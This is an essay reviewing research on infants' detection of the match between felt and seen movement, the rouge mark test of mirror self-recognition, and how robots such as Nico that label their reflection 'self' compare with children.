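# Infant contingency detection and mirror self-recognition as a yardstick for robots

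## Two mirror tasks and the year between them

Mirror self-recognition is the ability to treat the image in a mirror as an image of oneself. Psychologists study it in infants, apes and a few other animals, and roboticists have tried to build it into machines. The usual measure for children is the rouge test. An adult secretly puts a spot of colour on the child's face, and the child passes if they touch the spot on their own face after seeing it in the mirror. Researchers who work with animals or machines call this procedure the mark test.

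Many children do not pass the mark test until they are about a year and a half old, which is odd given what they can do at five months. Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, showed five-month-olds a live video of their own legs next to a video of legs that moved independently of them. The infants spent about two thirds of their looking time on the legs that were not moving with theirs, so they could tell the two apart. Detecting that an image moves as they do seems like a good part of what they would need to work out whose image it is, yet many take about another year to touch the mark.

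The delay seems even odder when compared with results from robots. In *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, Gold and Scassellati (2007) let a small humanoid robot called Nico watch its own arm for four minutes and then put it in front of a mirror. After one complete arm movement, Nico's program labelled the reflection "self", and the label was correct in all twenty repetitions. Scassellati told Yale Alumni Magazine, in *I, robot*, that Nico does this with "this dumb simple algorithm."

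Gold and Scassellati compare the robot's four minutes with the nearly two years that human children take. The comparison is uneven because the robot learned to label a moving patch of an image, whereas children learn to touch the right part of their face.

### The rouge test

The psychologists Gordon Gallup and Beulah Amsterdam invented the mirror test independently, Gallup for chimpanzees and monkeys in 1970 and Amsterdam for human infants two years later (Bard, Todd and colleagues, 2006, *Self-awareness in human and chimpanzee infants*).

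In *Self-Recognition in Primates*, Gallup reports that each chimpanzee lived for ten days in a small cage facing a full-length mirror before it was marked. At first the chimpanzees bobbed, vocalised and made threats, as they would at a stranger. After two or three days they began to use the mirror to pick food from between their teeth and groom parts of the body they could not otherwise see. Gallup took this to mean that they had worked out where the image came from, but he worried that other people would not trust his impression, so he used the mark to check it.

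Gallup anaesthetised each chimpanzee so that it would not notice him painting a red dye on the ridge of one eyebrow and the top of the opposite ear. The dye had no smell and could not be felt once on the skin (Gallup had tried it on his own), and the chimpanzee could not see either spot without a mirror. After the animals woke, observers counted how often they touched the marked places with no mirror present, then brought the mirror back. Touches to the marks rose more than 25-fold. Some animals also looked at or sniffed the fingers they had used. Other chimpanzees, marked in the same way but with no earlier experience of mirrors, never touched the marks and reacted to the reflection as if it were another chimpanzee.

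*Mirror self-image reactions before age two* (Amsterdam, 1972) introduced an infant version of the mark test that is gentler and looser, with no anaesthesia. The mother applies a spot of rouge beside the child's nose without letting the child notice.

Asendorpf, Warkentin and Baudonnière (1996), in *Self-Awareness and Other-Awareness II*, describe such a session in full. An experimenter plays with the child in front of a mirror until the child has looked at their own reflected face at least three times. Then, while wiping the child's nose, the parent secretly leaves a large dot of rouge below the right eye. The child goes back to the mirror, and the experimenter again makes sure the child looks three times. When the child first looks at the mark, the experimenter asks, "Who is that?" Two observers later watch the video separately and count the child as a recogniser if the child tries even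 once to touch the mark or the matching place on the other cheek.

That rule is more lenient than Gallup's for chimpanzees, which compared touches with the mirror against touches without it. Researchers who test infants and those who test chimpanzees have never quite agreed on what counts as a pass. *Robot in the mirror* (Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lists the two sets of criteria side by side. Amsterdam's criteria for infants include touching the rouge, turning the head to observe the nose, pointing to oneself and saying one's own name. Gallup's require either a drop in social behaviour towards the mirror and a rise in self-directed behaviour, or touches to the mark. In *The Mirror Test*, Gallup, who invented the chimpanzee version, and his co-authors Anderson and Shillito call the infant version "less rigorous".

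The choice of criteria matters. Bard and colleagues found that help from the mother during the session appears to raise children's performance, perhaps because it prompts well-rehearsed replies such as the child's own name. A child who has learned to say "Anna" at mirrors may not have the self-recognition that the rouge was meant to detect. From here on, a pass means touching the mark.

In Western samples, according to Southgate

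*How does the developing mind construct a self?* (2026) reports that roughly half of infants pass the mirror self-recognition test by 18 months and almost all by 24. *Development of visual self recognition in infancy* (Bahrick, Moss and Fadil, 1996) reports that infants typically first try to wipe off the spot between 15 and 20 months.

These figures are less certain than they look, because a child may recognise the face in the mirror and not mind the spot. In the session described above, 45% of 42 eighteen-month-olds touched the mark and 29% clearly did not recognise themselves by the test's standard. The other 26% either gazed quietly at their reflection for at least five seconds without reaching for the mark, or touched the nose or mouth instead. Asendorpf and colleagues therefore tried a second version on another group. Before the marking, each child helped to clean a spot of rouge off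 a doll's face. Later, the experimenters gave any child who had not reached for their own mark a tissue and asked for help to "clean the face", without hinting whose. In this version, 61% of 56 children counted as recognisers. The difference between the versions was small enough to be chance, and the experimenters tested one group after the other instead of mixing them. It still seems reasonable to conclude, as they did, that the ordinary test misses some children and that the age at which half of children recognise themselves is probably a little below 18 months.

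A child might also touch their own cheek without recognizing themselves, because they see what they take to be another child with a dirty cheek and check their own just in case. Hoffmann and colleagues hold that such a touch should not count and that experimenters should control for it. Because the rouge test can err in both directions, "rouge test" and "mirror self-recognition" are not interchangeable terms.

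### Feeling a movement and seeing it

The five-month-old's ability depends on proprioception, the sense of one's own movement and posture. It is how people know roughly where a raised arm is with their eyes shut. Bahrick and Watson limit the term to information from the muscles, joints and tendons, from the balance organs of the inner ear, and from the nerve pathways that carry commands to the muscles. The readings from a robot's motors and joints are its nearest equivalent.

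Proprioception helps people pick out their own body when it matches what they see. Rochat and Striano (2000), in *Perceived self in infancy*, give the everyday example of a person's hand crossing their field of view. The person sees and feels the hand move at the same time and by a matching amount. Someone else's hand might look much the same, but the person wouldn't feel it move.

This dependence of seen movement on felt or commanded movement is called visual-proprioceptive contingency. "Contingency" here means that one thing depends on another, and it comes in degrees. If a baby's kick switches on a lamp, the light depends on the kick but does not resemble it. If a ribbon ties the baby's leg to a hanging mobile, a harder kick gives a bigger swing, though the mobile still sways in its own way. A mirror or live video reproduces the timing, direction and force of the kick together. Bahrick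 and Watson suggested that this perfect match may mark out the self for an infant, and that looser matches, such as a mother answering a smile in her own way, may mark out other people and things. A display is called contingent if the image moves exactly as the viewer moves, and noncontingent if it is a recording or a picture of another infant.

Since a five-month-old cannot report any of this, researchers measure looking time. They put two displays side by side and record how long the infant looks at each. An infant who spends 66 out of 100 seconds looking at the left display might just like the left side. But if the experimenters swap the sides from one infant to the next, and the group still looks longer at one kind of display, they must be able to tell the two kinds apart. The person timing the looks should not know which display is on which side, a precaution that Bahrick and Watson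 took.

Infants who look longer at either their own legs or a stranger's have told the two displays apart. An even split is harder to interpret, because the infants may have noticed the difference and found both displays equally interesting. Looking times also cannot show what an infant takes a display to be. Bahrick and Watson stated explicitly that their results could not settle whether the infants perceived the matching legs as themselves or only responded to the match.

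### What "passing a mirror test" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three achievements, and much of the confusion about robots comes from sliding between them.

One task tests whether infants look differently at a live image, usually by averaging the difference in gaze over a group. The infant only has to look at the image or away from it. The task does not require a mark or a face, and the leg experiments replaced the mirror with a screen that behaved like one in some respects.

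Another is reflection classification, where a robot assigns its mirror image to the category "self". Nico's program classified each moving region in its camera image as "self", "animate other" or "inanimate". In one way this goes further than the infant's looking, because the program gives each region an explicit label. But its designers supplied the categories and their names. If they had called the first one "moves when my motors run", the robot would have behaved identically. Nico also did nothing with the classification and kept making the same random arm movements in front of the mirror.

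Touching the mark requires more than either. The child sees a spot in the mirror and has to reach for the matching place on their own body, which they cannot see directly. They must also notice that the spot is unusual and care enough to reach. Gold and Scassellati acknowledged that Nico had not been through a complete mirror test, because it neither learned what it looked like nor linked a place in the reflection to a place on its body. They did not think these parts would be very difficult to add. They may have been right about the engineering, since Hoffmann and colleagues later designed a system for another humanoid robot, Nao, that picks out a mark on the robot's reflected face and triggers a reach towards it. But adding a component to a robot does not show that the robot already had the corresponding ability, so Nico's success has to be judged by what Nico did.

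Whether Gold and Scassellati were right to call that success mirror self-recognition affects more than wording. For Gallup and colleagues, mirror self-recognition indicates self-awareness, which in its simplest form is the ability to become the object of one's own attention. By that account, if a label of "self" counts as mirror self-recognition, Nico was self-aware after four minutes, a conclusion hardly anyone wants to accept. Gold and Scassellati concluded nearly the opposite. They argued that since so simple a program succeeds, the mirror test may not be about self-awareness at all, and may only measure how well an organism adapts to a new kind of visual feedback. Both arguments assume that the robot's label and the child's touch are the same achievement. If they are different, we cannot use what the touch shows about children to draw conclusions about the robot, or use the robot's simplicity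 to dismiss the touch as evidence of self-awareness.

Infants are useful here because the two abilities appear at different times in a single species. For about a year, infants can match the movement they feel to the movement they see but usually fail the rouge test. They may develop a self-concept during that year, meaning a representation of themselves that they can use in thought when no signal from their own body is present. Southgate points out that many signals that specify the self, including proprioception, guide action well before any such concept is available. Infants could also be acquiring something simpler during that year, such as an understanding of mirrors or an interest in having a clean face.

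A robot that can tell a live image of itself from other moving things, or can label its reflection "self", but has never touched a mark, can be interpreted in at least three ways. On a lean reading, it is only running the simplest process that could produce its success, a continuous comparison of its motor readings with motion in the camera image. On a rich reading, it has self-awareness or a self-concept. A more modest claim than the rich one is that it has something like a minimal self, the basic capacity to register a body as its own and an action as its own doing, without reflecting on itself. Evidence from infants bears on all three interpretations, but only as far as we understand the infants' own success at five months, which may also have a lean explanation. Rochat and Striano, who favour a richer account of early infancy, concede that young infants might merely be discriminating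 between different kinds of contingency, whether or not these specify the self.

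## How infants detect the match between felt and seen movement

To judge whether five-month-olds do more than tell one kind of contingency from another, we first need an exact definition of contingency. Imagine an observer who divides a session into short moments and notes, for each one, whether the infant's legs moved and whether the legs on the screen moved. The contingency is the difference between two probabilities:

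contingency = P(motion on screen, given that the infant moves) − P(motion on screen, given that the infant is still)

If the legs on the screen move in 90% of the moments when the infant kicks and in 10% of the moments when the infant lies still, the contingency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A live image scores 1 because its legs move exactly when the infant's do. A film of another infant scores about 0. If the filmed infant kicks 40% of the time, the legs on the screen move about 40% of the time whether or not the viewer is kicking.

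The probability of an event when the baby is still matters as much as its probability when the baby moves. A ceiling fan that never stops is turning whenever the baby kicks, but it also turns when the baby lies still, so kicking has no effect on it. Infants therefore have to be still some of the time to find out what they control.

A contingency of 1 is perfect, and anything between 0 and 1 is imperfect. The formula leaves out two things that matter in the experiments, one of which is delay. If a video shows the infant's legs three seconds late, an observer who compares each kick with the screen at the same instant will see a weak contingency, while one who compares it with the screen three seconds later will see a perfect one. Whether an infant can detect the contingency therefore depends on how long after a kick they can still connect it with what they see.

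The other is the form of the movement. A lamp that lights up with every kick and at no other time also scores 1, but it lacks the match in direction and force that Bahrick and Watson's perfect contingency requires. Temporal agreement (the image moves when the infant moves) is worth separating from spatial agreement (it moves in the same direction and along the same path) because experimenters can alter one without the other.

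The idea that looser matches mark out other people goes back to John Watson, who proposed in the 1970s that infants form their first idea of a social being from imperfect contingency. As Beier and Carey (2013) describe his view, infants prefer high but imperfect contingency from about four months, and this preference draws them towards people. They add that Csibra and Gergely later narrowed the claim to contingency with the turn-taking rhythm of a conversation. Some evidence supports the social half of the proposal. After watching an unfamiliar object beep in reply to an experimenter's speech, infants follow the object's "gaze" as if it were looking at something.

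The idea that perfect contingency between felt and seen movement specifies the self is attractive because it requires little of the infant. Almost nothing outside the body moves exactly as the body does. Even a toy that the infant knocks over doesn't match the infant's movement exactly. An infant could therefore use a perfect match to pick out their own body without knowing what it looks like.

### Bahrick and Watson's four experiments

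The earlier evidence was contradictory. Papousek and Papousek reported in 1974 that five-month-olds looked longer at a recording of themselves than at live video. Field reported in 1979 that three-month-olds looked longer at their mirror image than at another infant, though they smiled and vocalised more at the other infant. Both studies used faces, which is a complication because an infant could tell a mirror image from a recording by the eyes alone. Infants who look at their own eyes in a mirror always meet their own gaze and never see the eyes move, whereas the eyes in a recording wander.

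Bahrick and Watson kept the eyes out of view by filming only the legs. In their first experiment, twenty five-month-olds sat facing two television screens for four minutes. One screen showed the infant's own legs live and the other showed another infant's legs. The camera was upside down near the infant's head so that the legs appeared as they do when infants look down at themselves, with the feet pointing up the screen and the right leg on the right. All the infants wore bright yellow booties and sat on a blue cloth, so their feet looked much alike.

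Infants might still have preferred the other child's legs just because they kicked more. To guard against this, the experimenters recorded each infant's live image and showed it to the next infant as the film of the "other" child, a method called a yoked control. Nearly every film therefore appeared once as an infant's own legs and once as a stranger's, so differences in how much the infants kicked balanced out over the group.

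The infants spent 65% of their looking time on the other child's legs, and 16 of the 20 looked at them for more than half the time. Eye contact and the amount of movement could not explain this preference. But the infants could see their own legs directly, so they might have compared them with the picture on the screen by sight, without using proprioception.

In the second experiment, a large bib prevented infants from making that comparison. The experimenters tied the top round the infant's neck and fixed the bottom to a wooden tray, hiding everything below the waist. Twenty more infants spent 66% of their looking time on the other child's legs, and 17 of them looked at those legs most of the time. Hiding the infants' own legs made no noticeable difference.

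The infants might still have recognised their own legs by the clothes above the booties, the shape of the leg or a personal style of kicking. Bahrick and Watson thought this unlikely at five months, but Bahrick and colleagues later found that infants can tell their own face from another infant's by three months, so it was worth checking. In the third experiment, both screens showed the infant's own legs in the same clothes, one live and the other recorded a few minutes earlier. With the bib still in place, twenty infants spent 69% of their looking time on the recording, and 18 of them preferred it.

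This third experiment has its own weaknesses. It had no yoked control, so the infants may have kicked more during one film than the other, and Bahrick and Watson had only a casual impression that they did not. But the second experiment had balanced the amount of kicking and found nearly the same preference, so a sceptic would need a different explanation for each result. The infants had also watched their legs live for four minutes while the experimenters made the recording, and may have tired of live pictures. Bahrick and Watson's answer seems right, that infants can only tire of live pictures in particular if they can tell them from recordings. Across the three experiments, 51 of 60 infants looked mostly at the noncontingent screen.

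The reason for this preference is less clear. Bahrick and Watson suggested that the live picture was dull because it showed the infants nothing they could not already feel, or perhaps unpleasant because it showed their legs in the wrong place. In the first experiment the preference was .66 in the first minute and .68 in the last, so if boredom was the reason, it must have set in within the first minute.

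If older infants find a perfect match dull, younger ones might find it fascinating. Bahrick and Watson therefore repeated the bib experiment with 29 three-month-olds. The average share of looking at the other child's legs was .47, no different from chance, but only three infants fell between .4 and .6, while 14 fell below that range and 12 above it. The spread was significantly more extreme than at five months.

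Bahrick and Watson interpreted these two peaks as a possible transition at about three months, with some infants still absorbed in the perfect match and others already more interested in the other child's legs. They acknowledged that a simpler explanation would also fit. If each three-month-old settled on one side and kept looking there, half would by chance have settled on their own legs and half on the other child's, and the same two peaks would appear even if no infant had detected the match.

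Reddy, Chisholm and colleagues (2007) provide better evidence for early detection in *Facing the perfect contingency*. They showed fourteen nine-week-olds live video of themselves, then a replay, then live video again, and retested ten of them at thirteen weeks. The infants responded differently to live and replayed images, and where age made a difference, their responses lasted longer at nine weeks than at thirteen. This fits the idea that infants' interest in their own image fades over these weeks, but they could have lost interest in the whole set-up rather than in the contingency specifically.

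### Timing and direction

A live image matches the infant's movement in both time and space, so Bahrick and Watson's results cannot show which kind of match the infants used. In *Spatial Determinants in the Perception of Self-Produced Leg Movements* (1995), Rochat and Morgan separated the two by showing sixty infants, aged three to five months, live views of their own legs on two screens. Both views matched the infants' movements exactly in time but differed in spatial arrangement. The infants looked longer at a view that swapped left and right, so that a kick to the left appeared as a kick to the right. They also kicked more while looking at it.

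The timing was the same on both screens, so it cannot explain the preference. The infants must have registered something about the direction of their movements. The extra kicking is what one would expect if they were testing an image that moved when they did but in the wrong direction, although they may just have been more excited by it.

Mark Schmuckler found a related effect using one live and one noncontingent display. Infants still preferred the noncontingent display when he showed the live image from a new viewpoint without reversing it, but not when he reversed it from left to right. Together with Rochat and Morgan's result, this suggests that infants can tolerate a change of angle, and so do not compare what they feel with a fixed picture of how their limbs ought to look. When the live image moves in the opposite direction, however, they seem to find it about as interesting as the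 noncontingent one.

The display need not look like a limb either. Schmuckler and Fairhall (2001), in *Visual-Proprioceptive Intermodal Perception Using Point Light Displays*, tested five- and seven-month-olds with displays that reduced a moving leg to a few points of light. Schmuckler and Jewell (2007), in *Infants' visual-proprioceptive intermodal perception with imperfect contingency information*, interpreted the earlier research as showing that infants can tell their own movements from another child's even without seeing the features of a limb. They then replaced the leg in the display with a fluorescent mobile fastened directly to the child's leg, which followed the kicks only roughly in time and space. Five-month-olds could still tell their own movements from another child's. When the experimenters attached the mobile indirectly, which removed the spatial match and further weakened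 the match in timing, the infants showed no sign of telling them apart.

So infants can detect an imperfect match, which makes a sharp line between perfect and imperfect contingency harder to defend. Watson's proposal might still hold in a weaker form, in which a closer match is stronger evidence of self. But neither Schmuckler and Jewell's experiments nor Bahrick and Watson's compared a perfect match with a close but imperfect one. In Bahrick and Watson's experiments, the alternative to the live view of the infant's own legs was a film with no contingency. The infants' preference for the film is consistent with a shift away from perfect contingency, but it does not show that they preferred imperfect contingency.

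The failure with the indirectly attached mobile may also reflect the limits of looking as a measure more than the limits of what infants can detect. Babies of two or three months learn to kick more when a ribbon ties their leg to a mobile, so they are clearly sensitive to that connection even though it is loose.

In *Development of body knowledge as measured by arm differentiation in infants*, Jacquey, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues (2019) ran a test of this kind on a screen. They put a motion sensor on each wrist of 104 infants aged four, six and eight months. For half the infants, one arm controlled a smiley face on the screen. The harder the infant moved that arm, the further the face jumped, but in a random direction. The other infants watched a replay of the face's movements from a session with another infant of the same age. The researchers concluded that infants seemed able to pick out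 the arm that controlled the face, with no improvement between four and eight months. If so, infants can use the timing and strength of a movement to detect what they control even when the directions don't match, provided they are free to show it by moving.

Movement also has problems as a measure. Jacquey and colleagues describe ribbon experiments by Watanabe and Taga in which one of the infant's arms worked a mobile. Two-month-olds moved all four limbs more, three-month-olds moved both arms more, and four-month-olds moved only the connected arm more. But other groups that tested three-month-olds with a connected leg found either no difference between the legs or a difference in speed but not in the number of kicks. It takes a lot of clean data to show that a particular baby has noticed a contingency. *Probabilistic tools to gauge 6-month infants' ability to detect contingency* describes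 an attempt to apply Watson's probability method to the arm movements of six-month-olds that gave no reliable results.

### Touch and sight from birth

Researchers have found that infants are sensitive to a related match, between felt and seen touch, within hours of birth. Jacquey and colleagues describe an experiment in which Filippetti and colleagues stroked newborns' cheeks while showing them videos of another infant's face being stroked. The strokes on the screen coincided with those on the newborn's cheek in one video but not in another. The newborns preferred the synchronous video when the face was upright, but showed no preference when it was upside down. *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan*, a review of how the sense of one's own body develops, gives the newborns' ages as 12 to 103 hours and takes the result to mean that basic mechanisms for perceiving one's own body are present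 from birth.

Newborns' preference for synchrony depended on the face being upright, which suggests that they were not drawn to just any two things that happened together. But newborns may simply pay more attention to upright faces, and a preference for synchrony can only show up in a display that holds their attention.

The newborns also did nothing to cause what they saw. An experimenter produced both the touch they felt and the touch they saw. Matching the two is a different skill from matching a kick to an image of a kick, which depends on signals from the infant's own muscles and motor commands. Newborns look longer at the image that matches, while five-month-olds look longer at the one that does not, which makes it hard to treat the two abilities as a single line of development.

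Age alone doesn't seem to explain this reversal, because infants well past the shift in interest that Bahrick and Watson proposed at around three months still prefer a match when the felt signal is a touch. In *Detection of visual-tactile contingency in the first year after birth*, Zmyj, Jank and colleagues (2011) tested infants of seven and ten months. The infants watched a doll's legs while an experimenter stroked the infants' own legs, and they looked longer when the strokes matched. This preference disappeared when the experimenters replaced the doll's legs with wooden sticks. The difference seems more likely to lie in who produces the signal. Infants who kick already have a good idea of what their legs are about to do, but not of when someone else will stroke them with a brush.

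Maister and colleagues considered a different explanation in *Self or (M)other?* (2020). An experimenter cannot match the strokes in a video as exactly as a mirror matches a movement, so the "synchronous" display might have the high but imperfect match that Watson linked to other people. A preference for it would then be social and unrelated to the self. Maister and colleagues thought this unlikely because children are bad at noticing short delays between sight and touch. In one experiment, even nine-year-olds judged a touch and a sight 1.2 seconds apart to be simultaneous. This is a good reply if infants' looking depends on the same kind of judgement, which can't be tested by asking them.

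### Delays and replications

If infants compare what they feel with what they see at the same time, an image that is delayed long enough should no longer match. Zmyj, Hauf and Striano tested this in *Discrimination Between Real-Time and Delayed Visual Feedback of Self-Performed Leg Movements*. Two screens showed the infant's legs live for a minute, and then one switched to an image delayed by three seconds. Three-month-olds looked equally at both. Six-month-olds tended to look longer at the delayed image, but the preference was significant only in nine-month-olds.

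The result with a three-second delay is weaker than Bahrick and Watson's, whose five-month-olds strongly preferred a recording of their own legs to the live picture. But their recording was several minutes old. A three-second delay may be harder to notice, because an infant who kicks in a steady rhythm will often see an earlier kick on the screen while making a new one.

A more recent attempt produced mixed results even with infants of the same age. Zmyj's *Infants' preference for delayed visual feedback revisited*, published as *Infants' sense of self revisited* (2025), reports two studies of six-month-olds. The first group showed no preference for the delayed picture. Infants who kicked more looked at it longer in the first minute, as expected if kicking gives them more chances to notice the delay, but the relation did not hold over the full four minutes. The second group came in twice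 and preferred the delayed picture on both visits, but infants with a strong preference on one visit did not reliably show one on the other.

The averages still hold despite this last finding, because a group of infants can show a real preference even when each infant's score is mostly noise from one day to the next. But such a score is a poor measure of how well a particular infant can detect a match, and an unreliable basis for predicting which infants will touch the mark a year later.

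Cai, Xiao and Gao (2025), in *Infants are Sensitive to Self-induced Motion in the Environment*, found that infants are sensitive to much shorter delays. Forty infants between five and twelve months watched three coloured shapes on a screen. One shape moved with the infant's own head, and recordings of earlier infants' heads drove the other two. The infants looked more at the shape they were moving, even when it lagged by 150 milliseconds. With a lag of 400 milliseconds, this bias was smaller at first but grew in later trials, which may mean that infants can learn to allow for a delay.

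Surprisingly, these infants looked towards what they were controlling, whereas Bahrick and Watson's infants looked away from it, although both groups produced the movement themselves. This counts against the simple idea that infants always find the effects of their own movements dull. A shape that follows an infant's head is a stranger sight than the infant's own legs, which might be enough to make it worth watching. Another possible reason is that these infants had two shapes to ignore instead of one. Whatever the reason, the direction of a preference is a poor guide to how an infant interprets a contingency.

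### What looking leaves out

Some researchers have therefore measured more than looking time. *Dissociating Measures of Information- and Control-Seeking in 12-Month-Olds' Contingency Exploration* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers attached a computer mouse to the leg of each twelve-month-old. Two identical pictures moved on a screen. The infant's leg movements controlled one, while the other moved along the same coordinates independently of what the infant was doing. The infants looked more at the picture they did not control, much as Bahrick and Watson's five-month-olds had, but their pupils widened more when they looked at the one they controlled.

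The researchers suggested that looking time and pupil size reflect different motives. In their view, infants look longer at the noncontingent picture to get information, but their pupils widen at the contingent one because they find it rewarding to discover that they control it. The wider pupils would be hard to explain if infants simply liked the noncontingent picture better. Pupils also widen with surprise and mental effort, so the reward explanation is less certain than the difference in pupil size. Still, the finding suggests that a display can offer infants something even if they look away from it.

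In *Infants Display Anticipatory Gaze During a Motor Contingency Paradigm*, fifteen infants aged six to nine months could make a robot clap by moving their right leg. Infants who learned the connection tended to look at the robot before it moved, with a median lead of about a third of a second. They seem to have expected the clap as a result of their own movement, rather than just reacting to an interesting event. The experiment was small, and the clap did not resemble a kick, but the timing of the infants' looks is evidence of an expectation, which is more specific than the preference shown by how long infants look.

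Brain measurements have so far given conflicting results. Kollakowski, Pletti and Paulus (2025), in *Maternal Interaction Relates to Neural Processing*, showed five-month-olds a video of their own face, either live or three seconds late, while an experimenter brushed their cheek. They used a cap that measures blood oxygen with light to record from the posterior superior temporal sulcus, a region near the side of the brain that helps combine the senses. They took their procedure from a 2015 experiment by Filippetti and colleagues, which had found more activity there for the live video. Kollakowski and colleagues found more activity for the delayed video, with usable data on the right side from 54 infants.

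Kollakowski and colleagues had expected to replicate the earlier result, which researchers had read as a sign that the infant's brain was combining sight and touch. They explained the opposite result as a prediction error, the extra activity that follows when an event does not turn out as expected, and argued that such an expectation is itself a sign of an early self. Either explanation is plausible. But if more activity for either the live or the late video counts as evidence of a self, then that evidence cannot depend on which video produced more activity. In both experiments, infants' brains responded differently to the two videos, and looking times had already shown that infants can tell them apart.

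### Detecting a match or perceiving oneself

Bahrick and Watson ended with two interpretations of their results. In the first, the infants detect information that specifies the self but don't perceive it as being about themselves. They respond to the match much as they might respond to brightness or a repeated sound. In the second, which Bahrick and Watson connect with the psychologist Eleanor Gibson, detecting the match involves perceiving oneself from the beginning. Bahrick returned to the problem in *Intermodal origins of self-perception*, asking when infants know that stimulation from the self specifies the self.

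The two interpretations predict the same looking times, so more experiments of the same kind will not show which is right. They differ partly over what perception is. For Gibson, the infant need not take a second step of inferring from the detected match whose legs are on the screen. Her opponents can accept that an infant detects the match and still ask what the infant does with it.

The experiments with objects give some reason to doubt the second interpretation. Infants respond to the match between their own movements and those of a mobile attached to their leg, or of a coloured shape that follows their head. If detecting a match were enough to perceive something as one's own body, they should see the mobile or the shape as part of their body, and it would be odd to say that they do. A defender of Gibson's view could answer that infants in these cases perceive their own activity, not their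 own body. That may well be right, but it weakens the claim, because an infant could then perceive that they are making the legs on the screen move without perceiving that the legs are theirs.

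## What touching the mark requires beyond detecting the match

The rouge test requires more than knowing whose face is in the mirror. A ten-month-old might recognise themselves and still fail because they couldn't find the matching place on their own cheek or didn't mind the spot. Until we know how much of the year between detecting the match and touching the mark is due to these other demands, we can't treat the whole year as the time it takes to develop self-recognition.

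Hoffmann and colleagues broke the test into steps to find out what a robot would need to pass it. The child first links the image to themselves, then notices the spot by comparing the face in the mirror with how their face usually looks. Next, the child works out where the spot is on their own face and moves a hand to it. The child must also want to touch the spot without being rewarded, since a child or animal trained with rewards could learn to touch marks while skipping the earlier steps.

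This sequence adapts two older theories by the psychologist Robert Mitchell. In the first, a child is likely to pass once they can match the felt position of their body to a picture of it and understand that mirrors show what is in front of them. In the second, the child reasons that the hand in the mirror is their own, that their hand is attached to them, and so that the body attached to the hand in the mirror is theirs. This reasoning requires fully understanding that objects persist when out of sight, and being able to think of one's own hand as an object. Hoffmann and colleagues left out both abilities because they would be very hard to build, and hoped that passing didn't depend on them. This was a sensible engineering choice, but it isn't evidence that children pass without these abilities.

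A child could make the first link, from image to self, by appearance or by movement. Mitchell noticed a problem with relying on appearance alone. Children can't recognise their face until they know what it looks like, and they may have to recognise it in a mirror to learn that. Movement avoids this problem, because a child who notices that the face moves exactly as they do can learn its features afterwards. So five-month-olds already have the information they need to make the first link, but looking times don't show whether they use it to conclude that the image shows them.

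### Knowing one's face and noticing the spot

To find out when infants know their own features, Bahrick and colleagues used recordings, which, unlike a mirror image, don't move in response to the infant. Each infant watched a film of their own face beside a film of another infant of the same age, both in yellow bibs against a black background. Of 32 eight-month-olds, 27 looked longer at the other infant, as did 16 of 24 five-month-olds, and the average preference was significant at both ages. Two-month-olds showed no preference. Three-month-olds showed one only in the second half of the session, and mainly with still pictures, so the claim that infants know their own face is less secure at three months than at five.

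Parents reported that all but four of the 56 older infants saw themselves in a mirror every day, which is probably how they had learned their features. But an infant could learn a brother's face in the same way, so recognizing a face as familiar doesn't require knowing that it is one's own. Bahrick and colleagues acknowledged that the infants might simply have preferred a new face to one they had seen before.

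Toddlers take much longer to pick themselves out of a set of photographs than to touch a rouge mark on their nose. Edison, in *The Development of Visual Self-Recognition in Infancy*, showed each child three instant pictures, one of the child and two of others of the same age and sex, and asked where the child was, using the child's name. No child chose correctly at 15 or 16 months, only one or two in ten did between 17 and 21 months, and seven in ten did at 22 months. Some of the delay must come from having to understand the question. Still, most of the children who could find their photograph could already touch the mark, and many who touched the mark could not find their photograph. The rouge test seems to require less knowledge of one's own face than finding the photograph does.

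Touching the mark may require very little beyond detecting the match. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the mark is usually so conspicuous that a child might notice it on any face, familiar or not. If so, the child doesn't also need to know their own usual appearance. Showing eight-month-olds recordings of their own faces with and without a spot would be a simple way to test whether they notice the difference.

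Edison reviews several experiments on whether older children who touch their face are responding to the spot on it. Bullock and Lütkenhaus found that no child spontaneously touched their face at a mirror when their face had no rouge on it. Lewis and Brooks-Gunn had seen some infants wipe their own face after noticing a mark on their mother or another infant, and such checking could produce a false pass. Johnson therefore showed infants television pictures of themselves and of another infant, each before and after the face was marked. From 18 months, infants touched their own nose when the marked face was theirs, but at every age they rarely did so when it was the other infant's. Infants do sometimes check just in case, but too rarely to account for most passes.

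Some researchers also look for embarrassment, because they reason that a child must connect the spot with themselves to feel awkward about it. *Just Before I Recognize Myself* lists coyness and embarrassment alongside touching the mark among the behaviours that appear between 18 and 24 months. Edison counted children as embarrassed if they smiled, looked away and fidgeted with their hair, face or clothes, and only 15 of 90 did. Edison suspected that a small room with few people in it had put the children at ease. If the setting does affect embarrassment this way, its absence is only weak evidence that a child has not connected the spot with themselves, though its presence is still useful evidence that they have.

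### Using a mirror

A child might recognise their reflection and still fail the rouge test because they don't understand that the things they see in a mirror are somewhere else. Researchers usually test this understanding with a toy. In Edison's version, an experimenter hidden behind a screen silently lowered a toy on a clear string until it swung just above the child's head. The child faced a mirror and passed if they turned round to find the real toy within a minute. The mother sat facing the mirror, ahead of the child and to one side, so that her gaze could not reveal where the toy was.

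Success at finding the reflected toy had no detectable relation to success with the mark. Of the 90 children Edison tested once each, 24% touched the mark but failed to find the toy, while 12% found the toy but failed to touch the mark. There was no clear improvement with age either. So children can touch a mark on their nose without being able to find a reflected toy, although the toy task may be a poor measure of what they understand. Edison cites earlier work by Robinson and colleagues in which more than half of children between 14 and 21 months failed to turn round even though the reflected toy plainly interested them, perhaps because they were happy to look at it in the mirror.

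The amount of practice with mirrors doesn't seem to matter much either, at least within the range found in Western homes. Edison's 60 children with a lot of exposure did no better on the rouge test than the 30 with little. Priel and de Schonen tested children in rural Israel who lived in tents without mirrors. They recognised themselves at about the same age as children from a town, though fewer could use a mirror to find an object. Gallup and Povinelli objected that children without mirrors may still have seen themselves in hubcaps, bumpers and rear-view mirrors. That's a fair objection to the claim that children need no experience with reflections, but these surfaces very likely give less practice than a mirror at home.

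A general lack of skill with mirrors is therefore unlikely to be the cause of the year's delay. The rouge test requires the narrower skill of connecting a place on a reflected face with a place on one's own.

### Reaching for a place one cannot see

People can swat a fly on their cheek without looking. This requires the brain to convert a place on the skin into an arm movement, allowing for the positions of the head and arm. Psychologists call this tactile remapping, and infants take a long time to get good at it.

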